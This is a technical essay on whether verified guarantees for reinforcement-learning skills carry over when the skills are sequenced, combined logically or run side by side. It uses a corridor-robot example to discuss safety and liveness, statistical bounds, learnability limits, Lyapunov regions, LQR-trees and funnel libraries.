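# Do Guarantees on Learned Skills Survive When the Skills Are Combined?

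## Skills, guarantees and three ways of combining them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It produces controllers for robots and vehicles that would be very hard to write by hand and are about as hard to inspect. Many researchers therefore train a separate controller, or skill, for each small subtask, check it on its own, and then combine the checked skills to perform larger tasks. Twenty skills can form 3.2 million chains of five, which is too many to test. This approach therefore works only if what engineers have established about each skill alone still holds when the skills are combined.

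### A robot, a shelf and a wet floor

A small wheeled robot starts at a counter in a supply corridor. It must fetch a box from a shelf at the far end and bring it back without ever driving over a patch of wet floor. We divide the floor into square tiles. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which in this example is the tile the robot occupies and whether it holds the box. An action is a move to a neighbouring tile or a movement of the gripper. The wheels sometimes slip, so an action determines only the probabilities of the possible next states. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action.

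A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. This assumption can fail. For example, if the floor dries over an hour and the state leaves out the time, the transition probabilities may differ between two visits to the "same" state.

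The value function of a policy π gives the expected return from each state:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting in s and following π.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the counter with the box and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If it starts three tiles away and its wheels never slip, driving straight there has a value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step. A Q-function gives this value for each combination of state and first action, so a robot with the optimal Q-function can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value. Value functions connect to guarantees in the special case where γ is 1 and the only reward is a single 1 on first reaching a target, because the value of a state is then the probability of reaching the target from that state.

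The standard definition of a skill comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which calls it an option. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy, and a stopping condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. One of the paper's examples is a routine for docking with a battery charger, which needs a policy only for states where the charger is in sight. The two sets that matter most for assurance are the entry set, which contains the states from which a guarantee about the skill holds, and the exit set, which contains the states in which the skill may end.

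Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, use a version with a time limit T, in which only a successful run ends in the exit set F. Their requirement on a skill with entry set I and policy π is

Pr(reach F within T steps, starting from s and following π) ≥ p, for every s in I.

The robot's "fetch" skill might have the dry tiles near the counter as its entry set, "at the shelf, holding the box" as its exit set, and p = 0.97. Because the guarantee applies "for every s in I", it must hold even from the worst starting tile, and this requirement causes much of the difficulty of combining skills.

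### Four things that go by the name of guarantee

Strictly speaking, a guarantee is a statement, backed by a proof or statistical evidence, that a skill meets a stated requirement whenever stated assumptions hold. In practice, people use the word for four different things.

The strongest guarantee is a proof about a model. An engineer describes the robot and its surroundings mathematically, and a verification method shows that no run of this model breaks the requirement. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) surveys the techniques. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the robot could reach from a given set of starting states. If that set includes no state on the wet tiles, the robot stays dry in every run of the model. Other methods search for a certificate, a function whose checkable properties prove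 the requirement. One example is a barrier function, which is negative where the robot starts and positive on the wet tiles, and whose properties rule out any path across zero.

These guarantees apply only to the model. If someone mops a different stretch of corridor, or the tyres wear and slip further than the equations allow, the robot may enter the water even though the proof is valid. Manganaris and colleagues note that reachability methods that propagate sets of states need highly accurate, deterministic models, and that most demonstrations so far involve small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. They also warn that a neural network trained as a certificate may lack the required properties somewhere in the state space, so it proves nothing until a separate check confirms them.

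A statistical bound can be computed from runs alone, without a model. If a robot attempts the task N times from independently drawn starting conditions and never fails, then with confidence 1 − δ its true failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/N). *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. (A skill that failed 5% of the time would complete 45 runs without a failure only about one time in ten.) A single failure raises the required number of runs to 77, and ten failures raise it to 306.

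The runs must be independent and come from one fixed distribution. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, list common lab habits that break this condition, such as continuing until enough runs have succeeded, or testing into the evening while the light changes. Even a correct bound covers only the conditions sampled. GS and colleagues tested four policies for a simulated four-legged robot, and one passed, with failures in 0.81% of 10,000 runs. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, scaled to 5% of each reading's range, the same policy failed 92% of the time, although the first bound was correct for clean sensors.

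Such bounds have another weakness when skills are combined. Testing a skill from randomly chosen tiles bounds its average failure rate over those tiles, not its failure rate from the worst one. Suppose the "return" skill fails from one starting tile in twenty and succeeds from the rest, so its average failure rate is 5%. If the "fetch" skill always finishes on that tile, the pair always fails. Neary and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case success rate their theory requires cannot be known exactly, and they estimate it from runs started at different entry states.

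A third kind of guarantee is a theorem about an ideal solution that learning only approximates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) define the safety of an option as the probability that every step in it is safe. They prove that for options lasting at most N steps, repeating a certain update at most N times computes this probability exactly. But the update requires the transition probabilities, which a robot learning from experience does not have, so they train a neural network to estimate the answer. In an experiment on one simulated street grid, a network trained in advance brought safety violations close to zero. The theorem applies only to the exact probability, however, and extending it to the network would require a bound on the network's error as well as the theorem's own assumptions.

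The last kind is a plain record of passed tests. Vincent and colleagues observe that robotics researchers commonly judge a policy on fewer than 50 runs and report the success rate. Such a record supports a prediction only if future conditions resemble the tests, and usually nobody has specified how similar they must be or in what ways. Forty-five runs without a failure may support a statistical bound if someone fixed the sampling rule and the number of runs beforehand; otherwise they are only a record. A deliberate search for failures is useful for finding bugs, but if it finds none, the result is also only a record.

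### In sequence, by logic, side by side

The simplest way to combine skills is to run them in sequence. One skill runs until it stops, and then the next takes control, at a moment called the handoff. Our robot runs "fetch" and then "return". Sutton and colleagues define the sequence *ab* of two options as running *a* until it stops and then running *b*. If *a* stops somewhere *b* may not start, *b* is left out, and our robot would then be left standing at the shelf with the box. Instead of fixing the order in advance, a designer could use a meta-policy, a rule that decides which skill runs next, to choose between a skill for the left-hand corridor and one for the right.

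Logical combination joins skills with "and", "or" and "not". *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) develops a version for goal-reaching tasks. If the corridor has several boxes, one of them in the wet patch, and a robot has learned the skills "stop at a box" and "stop on a wet tile", the combination "box and not wet" should take it to a dry box with no further training.

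For each skill, the robot learns an extended Q-function Q(s, g, a), the value of action a in state s when the robot is heading for goal g. An ordinary Q-function reflects only the nearest rewarding goal, so two skills might contain no information about a more distant goal that they share. With the extended functions, "or" takes the larger of the two skills' values and "and" takes the smaller. "Not" adds the value when every goal is desirable to the value when none is, then subtracts the skill's own value. The robot then picks the action with the highest value over all goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that this gives an optimal policy if the tasks share their states, actions and deterministic transitions, and differ only in the rewards at the goals. Here "not wet" restricts only where the robot stops, so the robot can still drive through the puddle on the way.

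Skills run side by side when they issue commands during the same time step. While one skill drives the wheels, another might move the arm to keep the box level. Each is then part of the other's surroundings. The arm skill may keep the box level provided that the base accelerates gently, and the driving skill may accelerate gently provided that the arm does not swing. A pair of this kind, an assumption about the surroundings and a guarantee that the component gives when the assumption holds, is a contract. Here each contract relies on the other, so neither can simply come first in the argument. The skills can also compete for the same motor, as when one steers towards the shelf and another steers away from the water. (Nangue Tasse and colleagues call logical combination "concurrent", but their method merges the value functions and issues a single action.)

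### What has to carry over

Let πᵢ be skill i, φᵢ its requirement, and Aᵢ the assumption under which someone has shown that πᵢ meets φᵢ. A way of combining skills turns them into one controller and their requirements into one combined requirement Φ. In temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on behaviour over time, the robot's Φ is "always off the wet tiles, and eventually at the counter with the box". The "always" part is a safety property and the "eventually" part is a liveness property, and the two do not survive combination equally well. Without new training, does the combined controller meet Φ under some assumption A that can be stated in advance? How much checking does it take to find out, beyond the checking already done on the parts? Using existing skills on a new task without further training, known as zero-shot composition, does not necessarily reduce the checking needed.

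The result of Neary and colleagues shows how guarantees can survive when skills are combined. Suppose the exit set of "fetch" lies inside the entry set of "return", and the skills succeed from every entry state with probability at least 0.97 and 0.98 respectively, counting a wet tile as failure. The sequence then succeeds with probability at least 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.95. Given the two skill guarantees, the only new check is whether the exit set lies inside the entry set, so the robot need not run the sequence. If the two probability bounds come from sampling, each at 90% confidence, the confidence that both are right may be as low as 80%. The combined bound also weakens as the chain grows. For example, ten skills with bounds of 0.95 each guarantee a success probability of only about 0.60, even if the real chain almost never fails.

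So a guarantee can follow from the guarantees of the parts and still be too weak to use. Skills can also work well together when no such guarantee follows, and this is easier to mistake for success in combining guarantees. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a chain of three learned skills succeeded in 85.8% of runs. This equals the product of the rates at which each skill succeeded after the ones before it (0.956 × 0.912 × 0.985), as it would for any chain. The finding is that each rate was within 0.03 of what the skill achieved alone, so the handoffs reduced success only slightly. The experimenters learned this by running the chain, not from guarantees on the separate skills.

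Separate success rates for two skills don't show whether the skills will work in sequence. *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026) describes tests of a robot policy on 64 ordered pairs of skills. Success was 98.0% in isolation and 14.2% when the second skill started wherever the first had left the robot. Moving the arm back to its home position in between raised the figure to 82.8%. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) explains that a skill can meet its own requirement and still leave the robot, the objects or the camera view in a state from which the next skill cannot work. Both requirements φ₁ and φ₂ may be true in such a case, but they give no reason to think that the first skill's exit states satisfy A₂, the second skill's assumptions.

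The same distinction applies to logical combination. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that their assumptions can be broken in practice with minimal impact, and in additional experiments with random transitions the combined policies were still optimal or very close to it. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) gives a counterexample with random transitions in which working goal by goal no longer yields the best policy. In the worst case, every subset of the goals needs its own policy, and the number of subsets doubles with each added goal. The counterexample is compatible with the experiments, which show that the method did well in the environments its inventors tried. Outside the theorem's assumptions, users have to test the method in each new environment.

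## Which kinds of requirement are preserved when skills are combined

When one skill takes over from another, whether a requirement still holds depends largely on whether it is a safety property or a liveness property. For the supply robot, "always off the wet tiles" is a safety property, and "eventually at the counter with the box" is a liveness property.

### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Once the robot has touched a wet tile, nothing it does later can undo that. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has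 some continuation that puts the whole run in P. However long the robot has wandered, it might still reach the counter. (The definition allows any continuation, even a physically impossible one, so "eventually at the counter" is a liveness property even for a robot locked in a cupboard.)

Temporal logic expresses such requirements with a few operators. "Always a" means that a holds in every state from now on, and "eventually a" means that it holds in at least one. "a until b" means that b eventually happens and a holds at every step before it. The operators can be nested. A robot that must keep going back to its charger has the requirement "always eventually at the charger". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give the example of swinging a pendulum up and holding it there, which is "eventually always up". (LTL is linear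 temporal logic, the version with these operators.)

In a reach-avoid task, the robot must reach a target while staying out of a forbidden set. This is an "until" requirement, such as staying off the wet tiles until the robot reaches the counter. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety property (the robot touches no wet tile before it reaches the counter) and a liveness property (it eventually reaches the counter). They prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

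Safety and liveness requirements need different kinds of proof. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that no step breaks. A liveness proof uses a quantity that falls as the program makes progress and cannot fall forever, such as the number of tiles left to the shelf. This difference largely explains why switching between skills can preserve safety but prevent progress. Two skills can share an invariant. If neither ever drives onto a wet tile, the robot stays off wet tiles however often control passes between them. But skills rarely share a measure of progress. "Fetch" shortens the distance to the shelf and "return" lengthens it, so a meta-policy that alternates between them every few steps could keep the robot in mid-corridor forever, even though either skill would reach its destination if it ran alone.

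### Eight requirements and four ways to combine them

In the table below, "switch" means control passes from skill 1 to skill 2 at a state in skill 2's entry set. The "and" column assumes a single policy has both guarantees. For "or", the designer picks one of two skills at the start and uses only that one. The "not" column gives the opposite requirement, which the original skill does not meet.

| Requirement | Switch | And | Or | Not |
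|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid H | Holds if both skills guarantee it | Holds: the run avoids both areas | Holds | Reach H |
| Reach G | Holds if skill 1 has already reached G or skill 2 will | Holds: the run visits both targets | Holds | Avoid G forever |
| Reach G, avoiding H on the way | Holds if skill 1 avoids H until the switch and skill 2 does the whole task from there | Holds for both tasks | Holds | Never reach G, or touch H first |
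| Stay in A forever | Fails unless skill 2 has the same guarantee | Holds: the run stays in the overlap | Holds | Leave A at some point |
| Return to G forever | Depends on skill 2 alone, if it is the last | Holds: the run keeps returning to both | Holds | Stop visiting G at some point |
| Reach G within T steps | Deadlines add: T₁ + T₂ for both stages | Both done by the later deadline | Holds, by the chosen skill's deadline | Stay out of G for T steps |
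| Succeed with probability at least p | At least p₁ × p₂ for both stages | At least p₁ + p₂ − 1 | At least the larger of p₁ and p₂ | Opposite holds with probability at most 1 − p |
| Expected return at least v | Returns add, the second discounted, if v₁ counts only rewards before the switch | Both averages hold, perhaps through different runs | At least the larger of v₁ and v₂ | Return on the negated reward is at most −v |

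"Avoid H" is preserved when the robot switches skills because skill 1's guarantee covers every state up to the handoff and skill 2's guarantee covers every state from then on. The condition on the handoff state is essential because a robot already rolling too fast to brake before the water is outside the safe set (the states from which some controller can keep it dry forever), so no second skill can keep it out of the water.

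"Stay in this room forever" is logically also an "avoid" requirement, since it forbids being anywhere else. In practice any switch breaks it, because a designer switches away from a waiting skill to get something done elsewhere. A more useful requirement for a library skill would be "stay in the room until the handoff", which the skill can fully satisfy before another one takes over.

The requirement "return to the charger forever" is different, because no finite number of visits satisfies it. If the switching eventually stops, whether the requirement is met depends only on the last skill in control. If the switching never stops, neither skill's guarantee determines whether it is met.

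A requirement to reach the shelf eventually becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, such as 20 steps, because a robot that misses the deadline has visibly failed. If "fetch" takes at most 20 steps and "return" at most 30, the sequence takes at most 50, provided "return" starts as soon as "fetch" finishes.

Expected return is harder to preserve. An ordinary value function for skill 1 includes rewards it would collect after the point where it now hands over to skill 2, so a bound on that value doesn't apply to the shortened run. A bound on the rewards before the handoff does apply. If skill 1 collects at least 5 and hands over within 10 steps, and skill 2 then collects at least 8, the total with discount factor γ = 0.9 is at least 5 + 0.9¹⁰ × 8, or about 7.8.

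Liveness can fail even without a switch. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, where action 0 moves the system to state 0 and action 1 moves it to state 1. The requirement is "eventually in state 1". Since state 1 is always one step away, the exact Q-function gives every action the full value of 1, including the action that stays in state 0. A policy that picks a highest-valued action may therefore stay in state 0 forever. The paper fixes this by adding a timer and requiring the policy to achieve the best score in the shortest possible time.

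A filter can override a policy's actions when necessary. In a test on a small drone, the flight stayed safe with a filter for safety alone but violated the full specification. With a filter built from the value function of the whole specification, the flight satisfied it. Adding a safety layer to a skill may therefore preserve the safety part of a requirement but lose the liveness part.

### One policy for both requirements, or one policy for each

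Suppose the corridor forks, with the charger on the left and the shelf on the right, and a one-way door closes behind the robot in either branch. One skill reaches the charger with probability 1 by turning left, and another reaches the shelf with probability 1 by turning right, but no policy can reach both. A policy that tosses a coin at the fork reaches each with probability 0.5 and both with probability 0. Separate policies can therefore guarantee each requirement even when no single policy can meet both.

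The situation is much better if a single policy has both guarantees. Suppose it meets each of two requirements with probability at least 0.95. It then breaks the first in at most 5% of runs and the second in at most 5%, so it breaks at least one in at most 10% and meets both with probability at least 0.90. This calculation doesn't assume that the failures are independent. The general bound is

Pr(φ₁ and φ₂) ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

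It gives 0 for the coin toss at the fork, which is exactly right. But it weakens quickly as requirements accumulate, reaching 0 for twenty requirements at 0.95 each.

If the doors at the fork open both ways and the robot must visit both branches again and again, it can meet both requirements. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) analyses an example of this form. Any policy that always takes the same turning visits only one of the two targets infinitely often. A policy that alternates between the turnings visits both infinitely often with probability 1, and it needs only one bit of memory. So two skills that each fail the joint requirement may satisfy it when the robot switches between them, but this must be shown by analysing the switching pattern, because neither skill's guarantee covers it.

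Another of their examples shows how "reach" and "avoid" requirements can conflict. An agent can stay where it is, which is always safe, or make a move that leads to the target or to a forbidden state with equal probability. If it must avoid the forbidden state with probability at least 0.9, it can reach the target with probability at most 0.1. The best policy makes a single random choice, moving with probability 0.2 and otherwise staying put forever, so it meets the safety requirement largely by not moving.

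Alpern and Schneider's results on logical operators are similar. Joining two safety properties with "and" or "or" gives another safety property. Joining two liveness properties with "or" gives another liveness property, but joining them with "and" may not. For example, "eventually settle at the counter forever" and "eventually settle at the shelf forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Negation doesn't necessarily preserve either class. The negation of the safety property "never touch a wet tile" is "eventually touch a wet tile", which is a liveness property. A skill that meets a requirement doesn't help meet its negation, which may be impossible to meet.

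The "not" in the Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids this last difficulty, but it restricts only where the robot stops. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to the route by penalizing passage through unwanted regions. In one version, the robot takes the route through the fewest such regions and will cross one if no clear route exists. In the second, it stays out of designated bad regions even where this may prevent it from reaching the goal. The second version requires training the "not" skills separately instead of computing them from existing ones. The proofs assume deterministic transitions and a large enough penalty. Leahy and colleagues explain that the penalty multiplier amounts to the number of extra steps the robot may spend on a detour. If a designer sets it too low,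 the robot will drive through the water whenever the dry route is too long.

### Requirements that compare runs

Every requirement in the table concerns either single runs or an average over them, but secrecy depends on how runs compare with each other. Suppose the box contains either drug A or drug B, and a bystander watching the robot must not learn which. No single run shows whether the bystander can learn this, because that depends on what the bystander would have seen if the box had held the other drug. Computer scientists call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

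Two skills that each reveal nothing about a secret can reveal it when combined. Here the secret is whether the box contains drug A or drug B. The robot tosses a fair coin before it starts. Its driving skill takes the left-hand corridor on heads and the right-hand one on tails. Its signalling skill shows a green lamp for heads with drug A or tails with drug B, and a red lamp otherwise. Each route and each lamp colour appears half the time whichever drug is in the box, so a bystander who sees only the route or only the lamp learns nothing about the drug. A bystander who sees both can work out which drug it is, because the left-hand corridor with a green lamp, for example, means drug A.

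Restricting the robot's choices can also destroy secrecy. If a meta-policy always chose heads to use the shorter left-hand corridor, an observer could identify the drug from the lamp alone. Safety and liveness properties, by contrast, cannot be lost by removing some of a program's possible runs, because each remaining run still satisfies them.

### A thousand cycles

Suppose each round of "fetch" and "return" succeeds with probability at least 0.999 from every state in which the previous successful round can end. The probability of 1,000 rounds without a failure is then at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is below 0.0001. With no time limit, it falls to 0, as it would for any fixed per-round bound below 1.

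For all 1,000 rounds to succeed with probability 0.95, each round must succeed with probability about 0.99995. Establishing this from tests alone, at 90% confidence, would take about 45,000 independent rounds without a failure.

A guarantee can cover an unlimited number of rounds if each round has a failure probability of exactly 0, which a proof about a model can establish for that model. It can also do so if the failure probability shrinks fast enough. For example, if round k fails with probability at most 0.01/2ᵏ, the total over all rounds never exceeds 0.01. But a robot's failure probability is more likely to grow as its tyres wear down.

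A requirement to keep delivering boxes forever can be preserved even when a requirement never to fail cannot. If the robot can try again after every failure, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.999 whatever happened before, it makes infinitely many deliveries with probability 1. Safety requirements are usually easier to preserve than liveness requirements, but repetition reverses this, because a single accident permanently violates "always dry" while a missed delivery only postpones the next one.

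### What finite experience can establish

The results so far assume that each skill already has its guarantee, but for requirements over unlimited time, learning a skill with such a guarantee is itself a problem. The usual standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, requires the learner to produce, with confidence 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best achievable. It must do so after a number of samples that can be calculated in advance from the size of the environment and the desired accuracy. Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible in every environment only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "a holds for two steps". This rules out "eventually a" and "always a".

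Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In both, each of two actions usually leaves the agent where it is. In one environment, action 1 leads to the goal with a small probability p and action 2 leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the other, the actions have swapped roles. Always taking the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, but until the agent has seen at least one of the rare transitions it can only guess. The number of samples N must therefore satisfy

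N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For 90% confidence, this is about 160 samples if p is 1 in 100 and about 16,000 if p is 1 in 10,000. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number fixed in advance is enough.

In concurrent work, *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety requirements, because these requirements are sensitive to tiny errors. An action that keeps the robot in a safe state with probability 1 can safely be repeated forever, but if the probability is 1 − δ, repeating the action forever eventually leads to a violation with probability 1, however small δ is. Discounted rewards don't have this sensitivity, because the distant future hardly affects them. Alur and colleagues also show that, for much the same reason, no general translation into discounted rewards preserves the best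 policies for "reach" or "avoid".

Later work gets round these results without overturning them. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) obtain a PAC guarantee by giving the learner one more number, the "recurrence time", which is roughly how long a run needs before its behaviour so far shows what it will keep doing forever. An engineer who knows the environment well might be able to bound this number. Wagner and colleagues prove that some knowledge of this kind is necessary for "return forever" requirements, where the number of samples must grow in proportion to 1/p for certain transition probabilities p.

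Other researchers gave up guarantees based on a fixed number of samples. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a learner can approach the best policy for any temporal-logic requirement in the limit, settling a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, strengthened this result for "reach" requirements, to which the others reduce. Their algorithm guesses that the smallest transition probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, tightening its error limits at each stage. With probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some finite stage onwards.

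The learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. But on one of them, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the computed bounds on the success probability began to converge only around stage 16. The algorithm had found an optimal policy long before it could produce the certificate needed for assurance.

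These limits apply to a learner that doesn't initially know the transition probabilities. It is still possible to prove "always dry" for a finished skill on a trusted model. For skills learned from experience alone, the limits are a good reason to attach deadlines. A fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies "stay dry for 50 steps and be at the counter by the end", so a PAC guarantee is possible. Any finite sequence of such skills also has a deadline, but an endless patrol built from them does not.

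## Chaining controllers so that each ends where the next can start

Switching between skills can prevent progress because skills rarely share a measure of it. Control engineers found a remedy before learned skills were common. They give each controller its own measure of progress, use it to find the states from which that controller works, and order the controllers so that each one ends in a state from which the next one works.

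### Regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

Suppose a controller steers the supply robot towards the centre line of the corridor. Let x be the robot's distance from the line in metres, negative on the left, and suppose that under this controller x changes at the rate

ẋ = −x + x³ metres per second.

At x = 0.5 the rate is −0.375, so the robot drifts back towards the line, but at x = 1.2 the rate is +0.528, so it drifts further away. The region of attraction of a goal is the set of states from which the system converges to that goal. Here, it is every x between −1 and 1.

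With one variable, the sign of ẋ is enough to find this region. An aircraft has a dozen variables, and nobody can solve its equations for every starting state. A Lyapunov function V makes this unnecessary. It gives each state a number, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and which falls along every motion of the system. For the robot, V = x² will do. Its rate of change is

V̇ = 2x · ẋ = −2x²(1 − x²),

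which is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except 0.

To get a region from this, an engineer picks a level ρ such that V falls everywhere in the set where V ≤ ρ, except at the goal itself. V must fall throughout the set, not just at the starting state, because the system might otherwise move somewhere V rises. A system that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise, and V keeps falling towards zero. With ρ = 0.81, the set contains every x between −0.9 and 0.9. The proved set is only an inner estimate of the region of attraction, as *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) points out. Here it misses the states between 0.9 and 1.

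### The containment rule and a juggling robot

*Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors* (Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, 1999) uses such regions to define a rule for chaining controllers. Controller A "prepares" controller B if A's goal lies inside the region from which B works. Because this condition applies to pairs, twenty skills require checking only 400 ordered pairs rather than the millions of chains they can form.

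The method gives top priority to the controller whose goal is the goal of the whole task. It then adds controllers in order of decreasing priority, each with a goal that lies in the region of a controller already in the list. At every moment the robot runs the highest-priority controller whose region contains the current state. Each controller drives the system into the region of a higher-priority one, which takes over, until the top controller is running. Position in the list gives the controllers a shared measure of progress, which a pair like "fetch" and "return" lacks.

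The combined controller works from any state in any of the regions. If no region contains an obstacle and each controller keeps the system inside its own region, the combined controller inherits that safety, and the system never hits an obstacle. Because the system doesn't follow a stored plan, a knock that moves it into a different region just activates a different controller.

Burridge and colleagues tested the idea on a three-jointed arm with a flat paddle. The arm had to take a thrown ping-pong ball, bat it around the workspace and over a thin beam, and bring it to rest at a chosen spot. They used 11 controllers, most of which juggled the ball towards different points. "Palming", which holds the ball still on the paddle, can't start straight after juggling because the ball is still bouncing, so a "catching" controller had to run in between to take the energy out of the bounce.

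The researchers proved that the chain is safe and reaches the goal if each controller works from its stated region, but they determined those regions through simulation and experiment. For juggling, they adjusted an ellipsoid until one simulated bounce appeared to map it into itself, and they acknowledge that their plots don't guarantee this. For the crossing over the beam, the simulator was too inaccurate, so they built most of the region from recorded positions of the ball.

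With carefully introduced balls, the robot succeeded in 49 of 60 trials. It lost five balls over the beam and six between catching and palming. The researchers then added backup controllers with larger regions that they could not show to be safe, and made the region for catching more cautious. Success rose to 57 of 60, even though the new arrangement had weaker theoretical support. Noise had been knocking the ball out of the theoretically sound regions, and the backups usually brought it back.

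In a third set of trials, which used wild throws, the robot succeeded in only 23 of 60, mainly because the arm could not reach many of the balls in time. The vision system also sometimes misjudged the ball's state, which briefly activated the wrong controller. This happened 98 times in the first set of trials, but the errors usually disappeared before the paddle hit the ball.

### LQR-trees

Finding the regions was the weak point. *LQR-Trees*, by Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009), automated this step for systems with known equations. The algorithm first approximates the motion near the goal by linear equations. It then computes the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the feedback rule that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort for those equations. The lowest achievable value of this sum from each state is a quadratic function of the distance from the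 goal, and the algorithm uses that function as the candidate for V.

Next, it looks for the largest ρ for which V falls throughout the set V ≤ ρ under the nonlinear equations. This means showing that the polynomial −V̇ is positive there. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is very hard in general, but a computer can efficiently check whether it is a sum of squares of other polynomials, in which case it can't be negative. To restrict the test to the set, the algorithm searches for a polynomial h, itself never negative, such that

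−V̇ − h · (ρ − V) is a sum of squares.

Inside the set, h · (ρ − V) is at least zero, so −V̇ is also at least zero. For the robot in the corridor, choosing h = 2x² reduces the expression to 2(1 − ρ)x². This is a square for every ρ below 1, and it leaves the margin needed for V to fall strictly. The proof therefore covers any interval that stops short of the true boundary. In larger problems, the algorithm raises ρ until the search for h fails.

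To extend the region, the algorithm picks a random state outside it and looks for a path from there to the existing tree. It computes an LQR controller that tracks this path, then a funnel around the path. The funnel's size and shape change over time, and any state inside it stays inside until the end. The algorithm computes the funnel backwards from the end of the path, making it as wide as it can while keeping the outlet inside the region already proved. It then repeats the process from another random state that the tree doesn't yet cover.

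For a simulated pendulum that has to swing up and balance, 13 branches covered 1,000 random test states in a row. A standard path planner that ignores feedback needed a tree of 5,600 nodes for the same kind of problem, though each node took much less computation. Tedrake and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, the funnels eventually fill the set of states from which the goal is reachable. The proof assumes, among other things, that the path search always has some chance of succeeding.

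In practice their calculations replace the true equations with polynomial approximations and don't bound the error, so the certificates strictly apply only to the approximations. Reist later described a variant that drops the formal proof and instead tests a hypothesis about each funnel by simulating the system from random states inside it.

### Funnel libraries

Building an LQR-tree requires knowing the goal and the obstacles in advance. A drone in a forest detects the trees as it flies, and computing a funnel takes too long to do in the air. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016), Majumdar and Tedrake therefore compute a library of funnels beforehand, one for each manoeuvre, and the drone chooses among them during flight.

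Each funnel consists of the states where V ≤ ρ(t), with V now measuring the deviation from the planned path at time t. The condition applies at the edge of the funnel:

wherever V = ρ(t), V̇ < ρ̇(t).

If V always grows more slowly than ρ at the edge of the funnel, no state can cross it. To allow for wind or an inaccurate model, the inequality must hold for every disturbance within stated limits, which widens the funnel. Suppose a robot corrects its distance from the centre line at the rate ẋ = −x and starts within 0.5 metres of it. After two seconds it is within 0.07 metres. If a draught can add up to 0.1 metres per second in either direction, the tightest bound after two seconds is 0.15 metres, and it never falls below 0.1 metres. The next controller must work from every state in this wider set.

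One funnel can follow another if its inlet contains the other's outlet. Majumdar and Tedrake relax this rule for aircraft, whose equations of motion are the same at every position. The planner can shift the next funnel to the aircraft's current position, so only the remaining variables, such as speed and tilt, have to fit. At run time, the planner tries the compatible funnels in order of preference and takes the first one it can shift so that the inlet contains the current state and the funnel touches no obstacle. If none qualifies, the aircraft performs a failsafe manoeuvre, which must work from any state where this can happen.

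For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, the planner always finds a clear funnel if the size and spacing of the obstacles stay within derived limits. The simulated quadrotor can then fly forever without a collision, because each funnel has a failure probability of exactly zero as long as the disturbances stay within their own limits.

They then flew a 77-gram model aeroplane indoors. It stayed inside the computed funnel in all 30 flights of a single manoeuvre. If the launches were independent samples from one distribution, the rate of leaving the funnel is below about 7% with 90% confidence. The computation checked the edge condition at only ten instants and ignored disturbances, so the funnel was not an exact certificate.

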